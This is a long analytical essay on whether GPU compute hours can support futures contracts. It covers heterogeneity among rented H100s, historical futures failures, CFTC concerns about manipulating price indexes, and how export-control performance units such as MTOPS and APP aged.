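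Reliability also depends on the size of the cluster. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or one about every three hours. At the same failure rate, someone renting eight chips would wait about nine months for an interruption. If the whole cluster lost 20 minutes to each interruption, Meta would lose 11% of its time, or 22% with a provider whose chips failed twice as often. The more reliable provider would be worth 14% more per hour to Meta, but almost nothing extra to the small renter. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, make a similar point from their experience at NVIDIA. They add that cloud companies advertise uniform capacity while hiding differences in the underlying hardware.

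Location has a small effect on speed. CUDO Compute's *Why identical GPU clusters diverge in production* cites a Llama run whose speed varied by 1% to 2% because of midday heat. Distance adds a delay that matters for chatting with a model but not for training one. Location also matters to customers who must by law keep their data in a particular country.

Software can matter far more. CUDO Compute, a GPU rental company, says that two programs for running models differ in output by 20% to 40% on identical hardware. But a customer who rents a bare machine can install either program, so rented hours differ in this way only if the provider supplies the software.

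The terms of the rental affect its price even when the machines are identical. In January 2026 the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's price range for one-year H100 contracts was nearly a third below that for on-demand rental. An interruptible hour costs even less, because the provider can take the chip back for a customer who pays more. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that established suppliers now demand multi-year contracts and larger down payments, which pushes start-ups towards providers with poor security or weak infrastructure. The chief technology officer of SF Compute, a company that vets data centres before renting out their chips, found that one promising site was in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

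### The 38% figure

Sceptics often cite research by Silicon Data, the firm behind CME's index. According to Transformer, this research found that the performance of rented NVIDIA chips can vary by "as much as 38%" in real conditions. That figure is the maximum gap, not a typical one. In the study by Sinha and colleagues, the average variation was little more than a third of the maximum. If the same ratio held here, the typical gap would be about 14%, but it may not hold.

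The percentage also depends on which chip is the baseline. If the slowest chip is 38% slower than the fastest, the fastest is 61% faster than the slowest, but if the fastest is 38% faster, the slowest is only 28% slower. A gap in one measurement may also not affect a customer's job. For example, a chip with slow memory can still do arithmetic-heavy work at full speed.

SiliconANGLE reports that identical chips gave very different results in more than a thousand runs of SiliconMark, Silicon Data's benchmark, and attributes the differences to the design of the surrounding systems. The benchmark measures arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and power use, but does not test a customer's complete training run. The article presents the study as independent, but Silicon Data sells data on such differences, and much of the article is favourable to Lambda, whose results it uses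 as a case study.

The article also contains evidence against the sceptics. One group of providers delivered high performance with hardly any variation, and their average and median results were almost equal. Lambda's machines moved data between the main processor and the GPU unusually fast but varied more. An exchange could remove much of the variation by grading providers if most of it lies between them, but someone would have to test every machine if it lies between individual chips, as in the five computing centres.

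### What research on futures predicts

Most new futures contracts fail, including many for goods that are easy to define. The economist Dennis Carlton's *Futures Markets* (1984) lists conditions that favour a contract, which compute meets only in part:

| Carlton's condition | Compute in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Prices are uncertain | Met, since H100 rents fell for most of 2025 and then rose sharply |
| Prices of similar varieties move together | Doubtful, since one-year rents rose by almost 40% while SemiAnalysis's composite index fell |
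| Many firms could trade, and few own every stage of production | Weak, since the largest companies build much of their own capacity |
| The trade is worth a great deal | Met for all compute, less clearly for short rentals |
| Buyers and sellers set prices freely | Mostly met, despite export controls |

Futures are useful when prices are uncertain, and uncertainty about compute prices may not last. Two investors told Newcomer that they had turned down deals with compute-trading start-ups because of doubts about whether compute is fungible and whether the shortage will continue. CME has also postponed the launch of its compute futures, which was planned for October 5. A future on frozen pork bellies traded in Chicago from 1961 to 2011. Pork bellies were still a well-defined product when the exchange delisted it, but according to Transformer, people had begun eating bacon all year round and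 prices had become more predictable.

Deborah Black's *Success and Failure of Futures Contracts* (1986) adds that a new contract competes with whatever traders already use. A hedger may prefer a liquid contract that only roughly matches their risk to a closer match that is thinly traded. This favours the exchanges, since compute has no established future to displace. A neocloud could hedge by shorting NVIDIA's shares, but their price depends on much besides H100 rental rates. A mediocre GPU future might therefore attract users now and lose them later to a better one.

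In *Success and Failure of Agricultural Futures Contracts* (2001), Brorsen and Fofana found that a futures contract needs an active market in the good itself. Homogeneity, the main subject of the debate about compute, mattered less. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026, so they failed the active-market test just when buyers had the most reason to want a hedge.

### Earlier markets in bandwidth and cloud computing

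In December 1999 the energy company Enron announced the first trade in a standard unit of bandwidth, a month's use of a 45-megabit-a-second circuit between New York and Los Angeles. Enron also set up pooling points, where one company's cables could connect to another's. Enron listed 321 bandwidth deals with 45 partners in its annual report for 2000, though its own figures deserve little trust.

A circuit with a fixed speed between two cities is easier to specify than an H100 hour, so defining bandwidth was not the main problem. Telecoms companies had laid far more fibre than customers needed, and prices were collapsing. Few buyers want to fix a price that will probably be lower next month. The large carriers also had little reason to open their networks to Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, but other energy companies gave up trading bandwidth at about the same time, so its fraud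 can't be the whole explanation.

Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange opened in 2015 as a joint venture between the German stock exchange operator and Zimory, a Berlin software company. It sold processing power, memory and storage in standard units, under common legal terms, and let customers choose where their data would be stored. It closed in 2016 after attracting too little business. The largest cloud companies sold directly to their customers, who often used services that worked only on one company's cloud. Standard units of raw capacity didn't make it easy for those customers to switch. Variety contributed to the lack of demand because customers wanted more from a cloud than the standard units contained.

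The closest precedent for today's converted compute units was the Workload Allocation Cube, created by the American software company 6fusion. It combined processing, memory, storage and three kinds of data traffic into one number so that customers could compare the costs of different clouds. In 2014 CME agreed to develop a market based on the unit, with immediate sales first and futures later. The futures never opened, so it is unknown whether futures traders would have accepted the unit. CME's second attempt uses a named chip and a rental price, which requires fewer decisions about how to weight different resources.

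Finance offers a clearer case of a badly designed unit. In 1975 the Chicago Board of Trade launched a futures contract on mortgage securities guaranteed by the US government agency Ginnie Mae. Sellers could deliver securities with different interest rates, which the exchange put on one scale with conversion factors. When market rates fell, those factors made old, high-interest securities the cheapest to deliver. The price of these securities barely rose, because homeowners were likely to refinance such loans. The contract's price followed theirs, so it was a poor hedge for mortgage lenders, who wanted to hedge new loans at current rates. Johnston and McConnell's *Requiem for a Market* (1989) describes how the contract went from over two million trades in 1980 to almost none by 1987.

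No seller chooses the cheapest machine to deliver under a cash-settled GPU future, but Architect's tables of price differences could recreate the Ginnie Mae problem. Suppose a table adds 15 cents an hour for a fast network while providers charge 40 cents more. Everyone converting a future into capacity would ask for the fast network, and no provider would want to supply it at that price. Architect would have to revise the table whenever market prices moved.

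### Oil and electricity

Harrison answers that other commodities vary too. The main American oil contract specifies crude of a stated density with no more than 0.42% sulphur, delivered to Cushing, Oklahoma. Most of the world's oil fails at least one of these conditions, but buyers and sellers still price it against this benchmark, with an agreed premium or discount for quality and location. A laboratory can measure a cargo's density and sulphur before it is sold, and refiners know roughly what each costs to deal with.

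Even these discounts can change a lot. American benchmark crude usually sold for slightly more than Brent, the main European benchmark, until oil from Canada and North Dakota began to reach Cushing faster than pipelines could carry it away. In 2011 the American price fell to more than $20 a barrel below Brent. Jet fuel prices followed Brent, so an airline that had hedged with the American contract was poorly protected. But the contract survived because it still suited American producers and many other users could switch to Brent.

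Oil can also be stored, which links its current price to its future price. If a barrel costs $70 today and storing it for six months costs $3, the six-month future can't stay far above $73, because traders would buy oil, store it and sell the future. Compute can't be stored, so it lacks this link. Chmiel describes a working paper that uses data from Silicon Data and Ornn and concludes that compute futures prices reflect expected rent plus a risk premium. Longer rentals may set only an upper limit on those prices.

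Electricity is also hard to store, but it is much more uniform than compute. Grid operators hold voltage and frequency steady, so a customer can't tell which power station produced a given kilowatt-hour. Prices differ by place because power lines have limited capacity, and some American grid operators sell rights that pay the price difference between two points on the grid. An exchange could similarly offer a contract on the difference between H100 rents in America and Asia. A contract on the value of a good data-centre network would be harder to write because that value varies by customer.

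### When price differences would be stable enough

The premium for a better machine can be large without spoiling a hedge, provided that it stays roughly constant. Suppose that a firm's rent equals the index plus a premium, and that the two change independently. If s is the standard deviation of monthly changes in the index and d that of changes in the premium, a hedge of the right size removes this share of the variance in the firm's rent:

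s² / (s² + d²)

With s at 20 cents and d at 10, the share is 80%, about the level American accountants commonly expect before a company may report a contract as a hedge. With both at 20 cents, the share falls to 50%. So the premium should move no more than half as much as the index. One-year H100 contracts failed this test badly in early 2026, when their rents rose and the composite index barely moved. That gap reflects the contracts' length, though, and premiums for board type or region may be steadier.

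Demand must also stay well away from the point where one kind of machine runs out. Suppose a market has 60,000 H100s on fast networks and 40,000 on slow ones. If customers who need a fast network want 70,000 chips, they bid against each other, and the premium for a fast network rises to what it is worth to them, perhaps 60 cents an hour. If they want only 50,000, the owners of the other 10,000 must rent to people who don't care about the network, and the premium falls to almost nothing. Oil refineries soften such jumps by changing the mix of crudes they buy. Compute would need many customers who could move their work between fast and slow networks, and providers who could upgrade a network without taking years.

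A published table also works best when the premium for each feature is the same whatever the other features are. Two board types, two kinds of network, four regions, three contract lengths and five grades of provider make 240 combinations, which the publisher could then price with a base price and only 11 price differences. But a fast network is worth more in a large cluster than in a small one, and so is reliability. The publisher would therefore need separate tables for different cluster sizes, and would have fewer deals from which to calculate each premium.

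Finally, someone other than the seller has to grade the compute. SemiAnalysis already sorts cloud providers into five tiers, from Platinum to UnderPerform, according to what an average reasonable customer would want. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) rated 84 providers in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, which they say cover 95% of the market by volume. An exchange could use these tiers much as Chicago's grain exchange used its inspectors' grades, but a single rating for an average customer can't capture how much more reliability matters to Meta than to someone with eight chips.

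Testing individual chips would allow finer grading. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* notes that a chip's performance relative to others stays consistent over time, so one test could remain valid for a long time, although testing thousands of chips takes a lot of work. It also suggests that users keep lists of slow chips and avoid them. If experienced customers did this, the slow chips would go to everyone else, and an "H100 hour" bought by a newcomer would be worth less than the average one.

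## Whether a published price can represent a private market

Inspectors can grade the machines, but a futures contract also needs a price, and most compute prices are private. A laboratory and a cloud company may negotiate a contract for thousands of chips without disclosing the rent. A cash-settled future is linked to the rental market only through a published price index. If the index is wrong or someone can manipulate it, traders gain and lose money based on a number that poorly reflects actual rents.

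### The American legal test

US law lets a futures exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" (Core Principle 3). The exchange must also be able to prevent manipulation, including of the settlement price (Core Principle 4). It can certify that a new contract complies with the law instead of asking the CFTC to approve it, so a contract may be listed without the agency having approved its index.

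In its request for comment, the CFTC repeats guidance on Core Principle 3 that requires a reliable, public and timely settlement price from a liquid market. An index firm could calculate its index correctly and still not meet this requirement if one company controlled most of the prices.

Several firms already publish a price every day or every hour, so timeliness is easy. Reliability and liquidity are harder to achieve because an index firm can average only the prices it manages to collect.

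### What the CFTC asked

CFTC chairman Michael Selig said that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute" and called the agency's request for comment a first step towards clear rules (Markets Media, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives*, 2026). *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the request proposes no new rules. But Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) takes the questions as a sign that the agency is prepared to regulate.

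The CFTC thinks that private agreements account for most of the market's economic value and that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate prices. It also has preliminary doubts about fungibility, standardisation and liquidity.

The CFTC's questions describe several ways a provider could move an index. The provider could change its posted price. It could send capacity to a marketplace whose deals count towards the index, or withhold capacity from it. It could also make or refuse deals while the index firm is collecting data. The CFTC asks what would prevent each of these, and whether a futures market would change which prices providers choose to post.

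The agency also asks whether the companies best placed to influence the index also supply the capacity or the prices. Index firms have ties to other parts of the market through backers such as DRW and Anthropic. Ornn publishes an index and also helps start-ups find capacity, while Silicon Data does not broker deals, according to Newcomer. A broker sees real deals first-hand but also earns money from them.

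When the CFTC can't observe prices, it asks what share of deals takes place at published prices and whether anyone has independently verified the transaction data. One possible remedy is to require the exchange to sign an information-sharing agreement with every provider and marketplace whose prices go into its index, so that investigators can check a suspicious price. But if a provider refused to sign, the index firm would have to drop that provider's prices, which would make the index less representative.

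### Different prices for the same H100

SemiAnalysis's figures show how far apart two H100 prices can be on the same date, even when one firm publishes both. The one-year price below is the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts.

| H100, dollars per GPU-hour | Composite index | One-year contract | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 3.60 | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 1.85 | 0.94 |
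| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.35 | 0.45 |

Contract length explains much of the gap, but the choice of providers also matters. In the first quarter of 2025, the composite was 60 cents above the top of SemiAnalysis's range for on-demand prices. Contract length can't explain that difference, since on-demand customers make no commitment. The likely cause is the extra weight the composite gives to hyperscalers.

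Completed deals can give yet another price. Ornn's index of such deals peaked at $2.94 in May 2026, and it rose 63% in one month that spring. If the index was never higher earlier in the spring, that rise must have started from $1.80 or less. This is about a dollar below SemiAnalysis's composite in March, though the dates may not match exactly.

These prices can all be correct because they are for different goods. A hedger could choose the index closest to its own contract, but nobody outside the private deals can tell which index is closest to the market as a whole. Collecting more prices of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a fifth of all H100 hours rent at listed prices averaging $2.80 and the rest rent privately at an average of $2.00. The true average is $2.16, but an index of listed prices stays at $2.80 however many listings it includes.

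Compute Desk tries to solve this with indexes that it says are built from verified private deals. *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), from its partner Perpetuals.com, instead describes the indexes as combining verified transactions with neoclouds' published prices to estimate the US price of renting reserved capacity for one year. If that description is right, the CFTC's worry about posted prices also applies to these indexes, to an extent that depends on how much weight those prices get.

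### How far one provider can move an index

Suppose five providers list H100s. Provider A has 40% of the index weight and charges $2.40 an hour. The other four have 15% each and charge $2.30, $2.50, $2.60 and $2.70. A then raises its listed price to $2.60. The last column shows what would happen if A listed $10 instead and the index firm had no check for absurd prices.

| Method | A lists $2.40 | A lists $2.60 | A lists $10 |
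|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | $2.48 | $2.56 | $5.52 |
| Weighted average, no provider above 25% | $2.49 | $2.54 | $4.39 |
| Average without the highest and lowest price | $2.50 | $2.57 | $2.60 |
| Median, each provider counted once | $2.50 | $2.60 | $2.60 |
| Median, providers counted by weight | $2.40 | $2.60 | $2.70 |

The cap reduces A's effect from 8 cents to 5 if A's excess weight is shared equally among the others. The simple median doesn't depend on A's size, but it moves by 10 cents, more than the uncapped average, because A's price was just below the middle and is now just above it. The weighted median is the worst choice here because A is so large that its own price is the median, so the index rises by the full 20 cents.

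Medians resist the $10 listing far better than averages do, but no sensible manipulator would post such a price, because checks like those in CF Benchmarks' draft method would reject it. The same checks would accept an 8% rise to $2.60. Medians would be safer with more providers, because the prices near the middle would usually be closer together.

A cap also works only if the index firm knows who controls each price. If A spread its chips evenly over three marketplaces that the firm counted as separate providers, each would have about 13% of the weight, and the 25% cap would not reduce A's total weight.

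### When manipulation pays

Provider A could profit by buying futures before raising its price. On 10,000 contracts of 730 hours each, a rise of 8 cents in the settlement price is worth $584,000. Raising the price may also drive away customers. Suppose that A rents out 1,000 chips on demand and that every one of those customers leaves:

- Lost rent for a day: 1,000 × 24 × $2.40 = $57,600
- Lost rent for a month: 1,000 × 730 × $2.40 = $1,752,000

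A gains ten times what it loses if the contract settles on one day's price. If it settles on the month's average instead, A has to keep its price high all month to get the same 8 cents, and it loses money unless it holds more than 30,000 contracts. Monthly averaging and limits on position sizes would together remove A's motive to raise its price. The CFTC asks how to set such limits for compute. Setting them normally requires an estimate of how much of the commodity is available for delivery.

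This protection is weakest in a shortage. When on-demand H100s have sold out, as they had by February 2026, a provider can raise its listed price without losing customers.

Completed deals are harder to fake than listings because someone has to pay the price, but faking them may cost little if few deals take place. Suppose the deals in an index normally cover 20,000 GPU-hours a day, and two colluding companies add a deal for 5,000 hours at a dollar above the market price. That day's volume-weighted average rises by 20 cents, though the buyer has paid only $5,000 extra, which the seller may secretly return. If the companies held 10,000 contracts that settled on that day's price, they would gain $1.46 million. Settling on the average of 30 daily prices would reduce the gain to about $49,000, still far more than the extra $5,000.

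A price index based on deals needs a minimum amount of trading and a way to spot buyers and sellers who collude. The CFTC asks what thresholds for volume, frequency and concentration would be appropriate. Private reserved contracts are large, so faking one convincingly would take more effort, but there are fewer of them and outsiders can't check the terms.

### Answers to the CFTC

The CFTC received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). One came from the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group linked to Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange known for perpetual futures. In a letter of October 20, described in EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026), the group asked the CFTC to permit futures on GPU rents and on token prices, with or without expiry dates, and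 to allow several indexes as long as each meets a standard of reliability. It also asked the CFTC to require exchanges to monitor trading, limit positions and borrowing, and disclose how their indexes work. According to Srinivasan's *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals* (2026), the group also wants the agency to keep judging perpetual contracts case by case.

When nobody knows which index is best, allowing several would let traders abandon one that proved unreliable and would prevent any single publisher from controlling the price of compute. But it would also spread the same traders over more contracts, and a manipulator could pick whichever index was easiest to move.

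A weak index would be a bigger problem for perpetual futures than for dated ones. A dated future is settled against the index only once, at expiry. Holders of a perpetual contract regularly make funding payments to one another based on the gap between the contract's price and the index, so someone who can briefly distort the index has many more chances to profit.

Index firms seem less worried. According to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), Carmen Li of Silicon Data called the longer review normal for a new derivatives market and said it did not change the need for reliable prices. Andrawes Bahou of Compute Desk describes his index as transparent and based on transactions. Both firms sell the data that the contracts would use. Sceptics such as Kelly Littlepage of OneChronos, who also has a product to sell, would object that better data can't produce one price for goods that aren't interchangeable.

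The Hyperliquid group's strongest argument may be its comparison with oil and gas, in which it cites Brent crude and Henry Hub as models for a benchmark. Many private oil and gas contracts set their price as the benchmark plus or minus an agreed amount, so the benchmark represents them because it determines what they charge. Compute companies could likewise sign three-year leases in which the rent follows a published H100 price. A hedge based on that price would then match the lease except in timing. But a customer that signs a long lease to fix its rent has little reason to accept rent that changes with a benchmark.

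Wider use of a thin benchmark also makes it more profitable to manipulate. Wong and Graham (2026), in *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test*, cite interest rates and onions as warnings for the new indexes. The best-known scandal over an interest-rate benchmark concerned Libor, the rate at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. For much of the 2000s, 16 banks submitted estimates for the dollar rate, and the compiler dropped the four highest and four lowest and averaged the rest. Suppose that the estimates were 0.01 percentage points apart and that the fifth-lowest bank submitted the highest estimate instead. The published rate would rise by 0.01 points, which was worth $250,000 on a three-month position of $10 billion. From 2012 regulators fined several banks for submitting false rates. Discarding extreme estimates had not been enough to stop them, because even small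 changes in the published rate were so profitable.

The traders in the onion case manipulated the supply of onions, not an index. In 1955 two Chicago traders bought most of the city's stored onions, then bet on a fall in price and flooded the market. Congress banned onion futures in 1958. A cash-settled GPU contract involves no stock of goods to hoard, but Architect's plan to turn futures into capacity would need protection against a similar squeeze.

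### What was trading by December 2026

CME and Silicon Data announced their plans in May, according to Kutler (2026), and hoped to begin trading on October 5. On September 21 the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and that it would extend its review by 45 days, to November 9. In November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News relayed a Financial Times report that the agency would take at least 60 more days, so trading could begin in early 2027 at the earliest. Perpetuals.com says the new review period ends on January 8, 2027, 60 days after the old one, though the CFTC doesn't have to approve the contracts on that date.

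An unnamed source told the Financial Times that the CFTC planned more meetings with index firms and did not want Wall Street to rush it into a market that was not ready. This fits the agency's questions, most of which are about the price rather than the futures contract.

CME objects that the CFTC is treating a competitor more leniently. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that in August CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product. Yet the November report in United Daily News lists Kalshi among the companies that had announced plans for such products. If Kalshi's contract also settles on a GPU rental index, Duffy has a point, since Core Principle 3 applies to every exchange. His objection is weaker if the contract uses a different price or limits customers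 to small stakes.

In a separate lawsuit about bitcoin perpetuals, CME accuses the CFTC of "blindly assenting" to Kalshi's plans (Keely, 2026, *CME, CFTC Vie For Win In Bitcoin Perpetuals Fight*). The CFTC replies that its decision hasn't harmed CME.

Other companies, including ICE, are also waiting. Nodal and Architect were seeking approval for compute futures in November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026). Newcomer reports that a start-up called Liquid Compute has applied to open an American exchange for compute futures and options.

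Futures began trading first in Europe. On December 3, Compute Desk and Perpetuals.com announced that four contracts, covering the H100, H200, B200 and B300, had begun trading on a venue run by PM MTF Ltd, which the Cyprus Securities and Exchange Commission regulates. The contracts expire quarterly and settle in dollars against Compute Desk's reserved-capacity indexes, which a separate firm, General Index, calculates and publishes. Compute Desk says the indexes meet the international principles for financial benchmarks and the EU's benchmark regulation.

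Only professional traders admitted as members by the venue can trade the contracts. A neocloud can't use them to protect its income unless other members are willing to take the opposite side. The announcements came on the first day of trading, too early to show whether any were willing. Perpetuals.com, which runs the venue's technology, will earn a share of the trading fees once they pass an annual threshold, but it had not yet earned any such share from compute futures.

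## How a unit survives new hardware, and who may revise it

Most of the planned compute futures name a particular chip, and the oldest of those chips, the H100, went on sale in 2022. Even a perfectly accurate index of H100 rental prices will lose its users as they move to newer chips. Legal thresholds also become outdated, because ordinary machines eventually reach a number that only the fastest once reached. Someone can revise the unit or the number, but every revision helps some companies and hurts others, which gives power to whoever makes it. American export officials have struggled with both problems since the early 1990s.

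### The MTOPS years

Export officials first used a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which gave a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Computers above a set number needed an export licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, traced the thresholds for the US Congress:

| Announced | Licence threshold, MTOPS |
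|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Military buyers there faced lower limits until 2000.

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. But officials left it unchanged for three and a half years, then announced four increases in eighteen months. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) wrote the 28,000 limit into the regulations in October 2000, less than three months before President Clinton announced an increase to 85,000.

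Officials were raising the limit to keep up with the market. In 2002 a single Intel Itanium chip ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000, exactly the new limit. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an office PC would have needed a licence under the rules of ten years earlier.

Congress's audit agency, the GAO, objected that the government was considering only which computers were widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) said the increase to 190,000 would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build themselves. The agency later concluded that the government had revised the thresholds several times without adequate justification. It had also found that officials never determined which military uses they wanted to prevent, so nobody could tell whether a new threshold was too high.

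The MTOPS formula ignored how fast a computer fetched data from memory or exchanged it with other machines. A buyer could also get around the limit by linking many computers that each stayed under it. By 2001 the GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank had all recommended dropping MTOPS. Its defenders replied that a familiar, imperfect measure was better than none.

### Weighted teraflops and after

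Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) replaced CTP in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at, and so overstated their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. APP counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions a second. It multiplies that count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The licence limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which a vector machine reached at a peak of 0.83 trillion operations a second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion.

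Officials also had to convert the old thresholds that remained elsewhere in the regulations. For each one, they found a chip with the same number of MTOPS, calculated its APP and rounded up. One threshold was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 from the 1980s, and became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. During the revision, officials found an exemption for computers of up to 500 MTOPS that they had "repeatedly overlooked". Since 1998 the controls had started at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption had no effect.

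APP's limit rose more slowly than CTP's had, doubling about every two and a half years between 2006 and September 2017 rather than about once a year. The September 2017 increase raised it from 12.5 to 16, according to WorldECR (2017). Part of the delay was procedural. The member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that had 40 members in 2006, have to approve each increase, and the US president then has to report it to Congress. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the members agreed on one increase in December 2009 and the president reported it in February 2011.

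APP counts 64-bit arithmetic, which is the wrong kind for AI because developers train most models at 16 bits or fewer. NVIDIA's B300 is a faster AI chip than the older B200, but APP would rate it about a thirtieth as high, because it does only about 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations a second and the B200 does about 37 trillion.

In October 2022 officials therefore added a separate test for AI chips while keeping APP for whole computers. A chip needed a licence for China if its speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA got around the test by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later officials dropped the link test, which brought both chips under control, and introduced the present formula. The 2022 version had lasted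 one year, compared with more than a decade for CTP.

### Amazon's EC2 Compute Unit

Amazon tried keeping its unit fixed. When it began renting out servers in 2006, it needed to describe them without reference to the processor in each one. According to Li and colleagues, one EC2 Compute Unit equaled the capacity of a 1.0 to 1.2 GHz Opteron or Xeon processor from 2006 or 2007. Customers could order eight units without needing to know which processors supplied them.

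The unit's definition stayed the same, but after a few years customers could hardly buy the reference processor to check a rating. Amazon alone decided how many units each new server was worth. The unit also measured only the CPU, not memory or GPUs.

Amazon has since moved to the virtual CPU, usually one thread of whichever processor the server has. A virtual CPU on a new server does more work than one on an old server, so customers must check which processor they are getting, as they do with a GPU-hour. Microsoft kept a reference machine for its Azure cloud, a server type called Standard_A1 that scores 100. Another type scores 160 to 190 per virtual CPU, and Microsoft offers the scores only as guidance.

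### An H100 contract in 2030

CME plans to list its H100 future for each of the next 36 months. If trading starts in early 2027, the most distant contract will expire in early 2030, when the H100 will be more than seven years old. A neocloud that still owns H100s and owes money on them will want to sell such contracts. Developers who have moved to newer chips will have no H100 rental costs to hedge, so there may be few natural buyers. The index will also have fewer prices to use. Under CF Benchmarks' draft method, an index with fewer than five providers left repeats its last value, so it could appear stable while the H100 rental market is disappearing.

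Old chips can lose most of their resale value. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, found that the V100's price fell from $10,000 at launch in 2018 to about $60 by March 2026, while the A100's fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. Their fitted curves also show prices falling faster as chips age.

Rents fall more slowly. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, puts the A100's hourly rent at about $3.00 in early 2023 and $1.62 three years later. If the later rent and the used price are for the same version of the A100, seven weeks' rent would pay for a used card. Most of the rent must then cover other costs, such as the server, electricity and building, or reflect scarcity.

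The preprint models a chip's rent after its successor starts shipping. The rent falls by 25% a year in "mid-life", 20% a year once the chip is a "commodity" and 10% to 15% a year when it is obsolete. The H100 enters mid-life in late 2024 at $2.58 an hour, as the B200 begins shipping in volume. It should become a commodity after about 30 months, give or take six, which leaves an 84% chance that it is still in mid-life after two years. The commodity price starts from 60% of the mid-life one, so the expected rent for late 2026 is:

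- Still in mid-life: $2.58 × e^(−0.25 × 2) ≈ $1.56
- Already a commodity: $2.58 × 0.60 × e^(−0.20 × 2) ≈ $1.04
- Weighted average: 0.84 × $1.56 + 0.16 × $1.04 ≈ $1.48

The preprint's price falls to $1.37 when adjusted for the risk that the provider goes bankrupt or fails to deliver. A cash-settled future has no provider to fail, so the higher, unadjusted price applies.

But H100 rents rose in 2026. The same formula gives about $1.76 for late May, while Ornn's index of completed deals peaked at $2.94. The preprint appeared in June, yet it checks the H100's path only up to late 2025, when the rent was $1.95. It also compares its $1.37 with SemiAnalysis's one-year price of $1.70 from October 2025, although that price had reached $2.35 by March. Its prediction for the A100 was closer, at $1.53 against the actual $1.62. The preprint claims to predict only the shape of the price curve, not its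 level, but a company that sold H100 futures at the modelled price would have lost money because actual rents were higher.

An old chip's rent depends on how it compares with newer chips and on how scarce compute is overall. In early 2026 scarcity mattered more, and any unit with a fixed built-in depreciation rate would have failed to reflect this.

### Linking one generation to the next

The easiest way for exchanges to deal with ageing chips is to start a new contract for each generation, as CME plans to do with the B200, so no one has to compare chips from different generations. But a developer who wants protection for five years has to sell one contract and buy another during that time, and loses if the two prices have moved apart. Each new contract also starts a new price history.

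Chain-linking keeps one history. Statisticians use it in consumer price indexes when a shop replaces one model of television with another. They record both prices in the same month, then follow only the percentage changes in the new one. Suppose that an index stood at 100 when the H100 rented for $2.50, and that the H100 now costs $2.00 and the B200 $5.00. The index is at 80, and the publisher switches to the B200. If the B200 falls to $4.00 over the next year, the index becomes

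80 × 4.00 ÷ 5.00 = 64

The month of the switch affects the index. If the publisher had switched when the H100 also cost $2.00 but a shortage had pushed the B200 to $6.00, the same fall to $4.00 would put the index at 53. Anyone who had sold the index would prefer that month, so the publisher should announce the date, or the rule for choosing it, long in advance.

Chain-linking also treats the whole price difference between two chips as a difference in quality. If the B200 at $5.00 did three times the work of the H100 at $2.00, customers who switched would pay 17% less for the same work, but the index would not change in the month of the switch.

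Quality adjustment tries to capture that gain by dividing the new chip's price by the amount of work it does relative to the old one. The B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the H100, so a B200 at $5.00 an hour costs $2.19 per H100-equivalent hour, a 10% rise from the H100's $2.00. The B200 can also run models at 4 bits, which the H100 can't, and at that precision it does about 4.5 times as many operations as the H100 does at 8 bits. If the customer's model still works well at 4 bits, the adjusted price is $1.10, a 45% fall.

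A price index can avoid that judgement by chain-linking, but officials who add up H100s and B200s under a cap can't.

### Changing the reference chip

A converted unit that sets the H100 at 1.00 will eventually need a newer reference. Li and colleagues prove that scaling all the reference values by one factor leaves the ratios between chips unchanged, and infer that the choice of reference chip favours no manufacturer. But a new chip rarely improves on everything equally. The H200, for example, has the same arithmetic speed and links as the H100, with 1.76 times the memory and 1.43 times the memory bandwidth.

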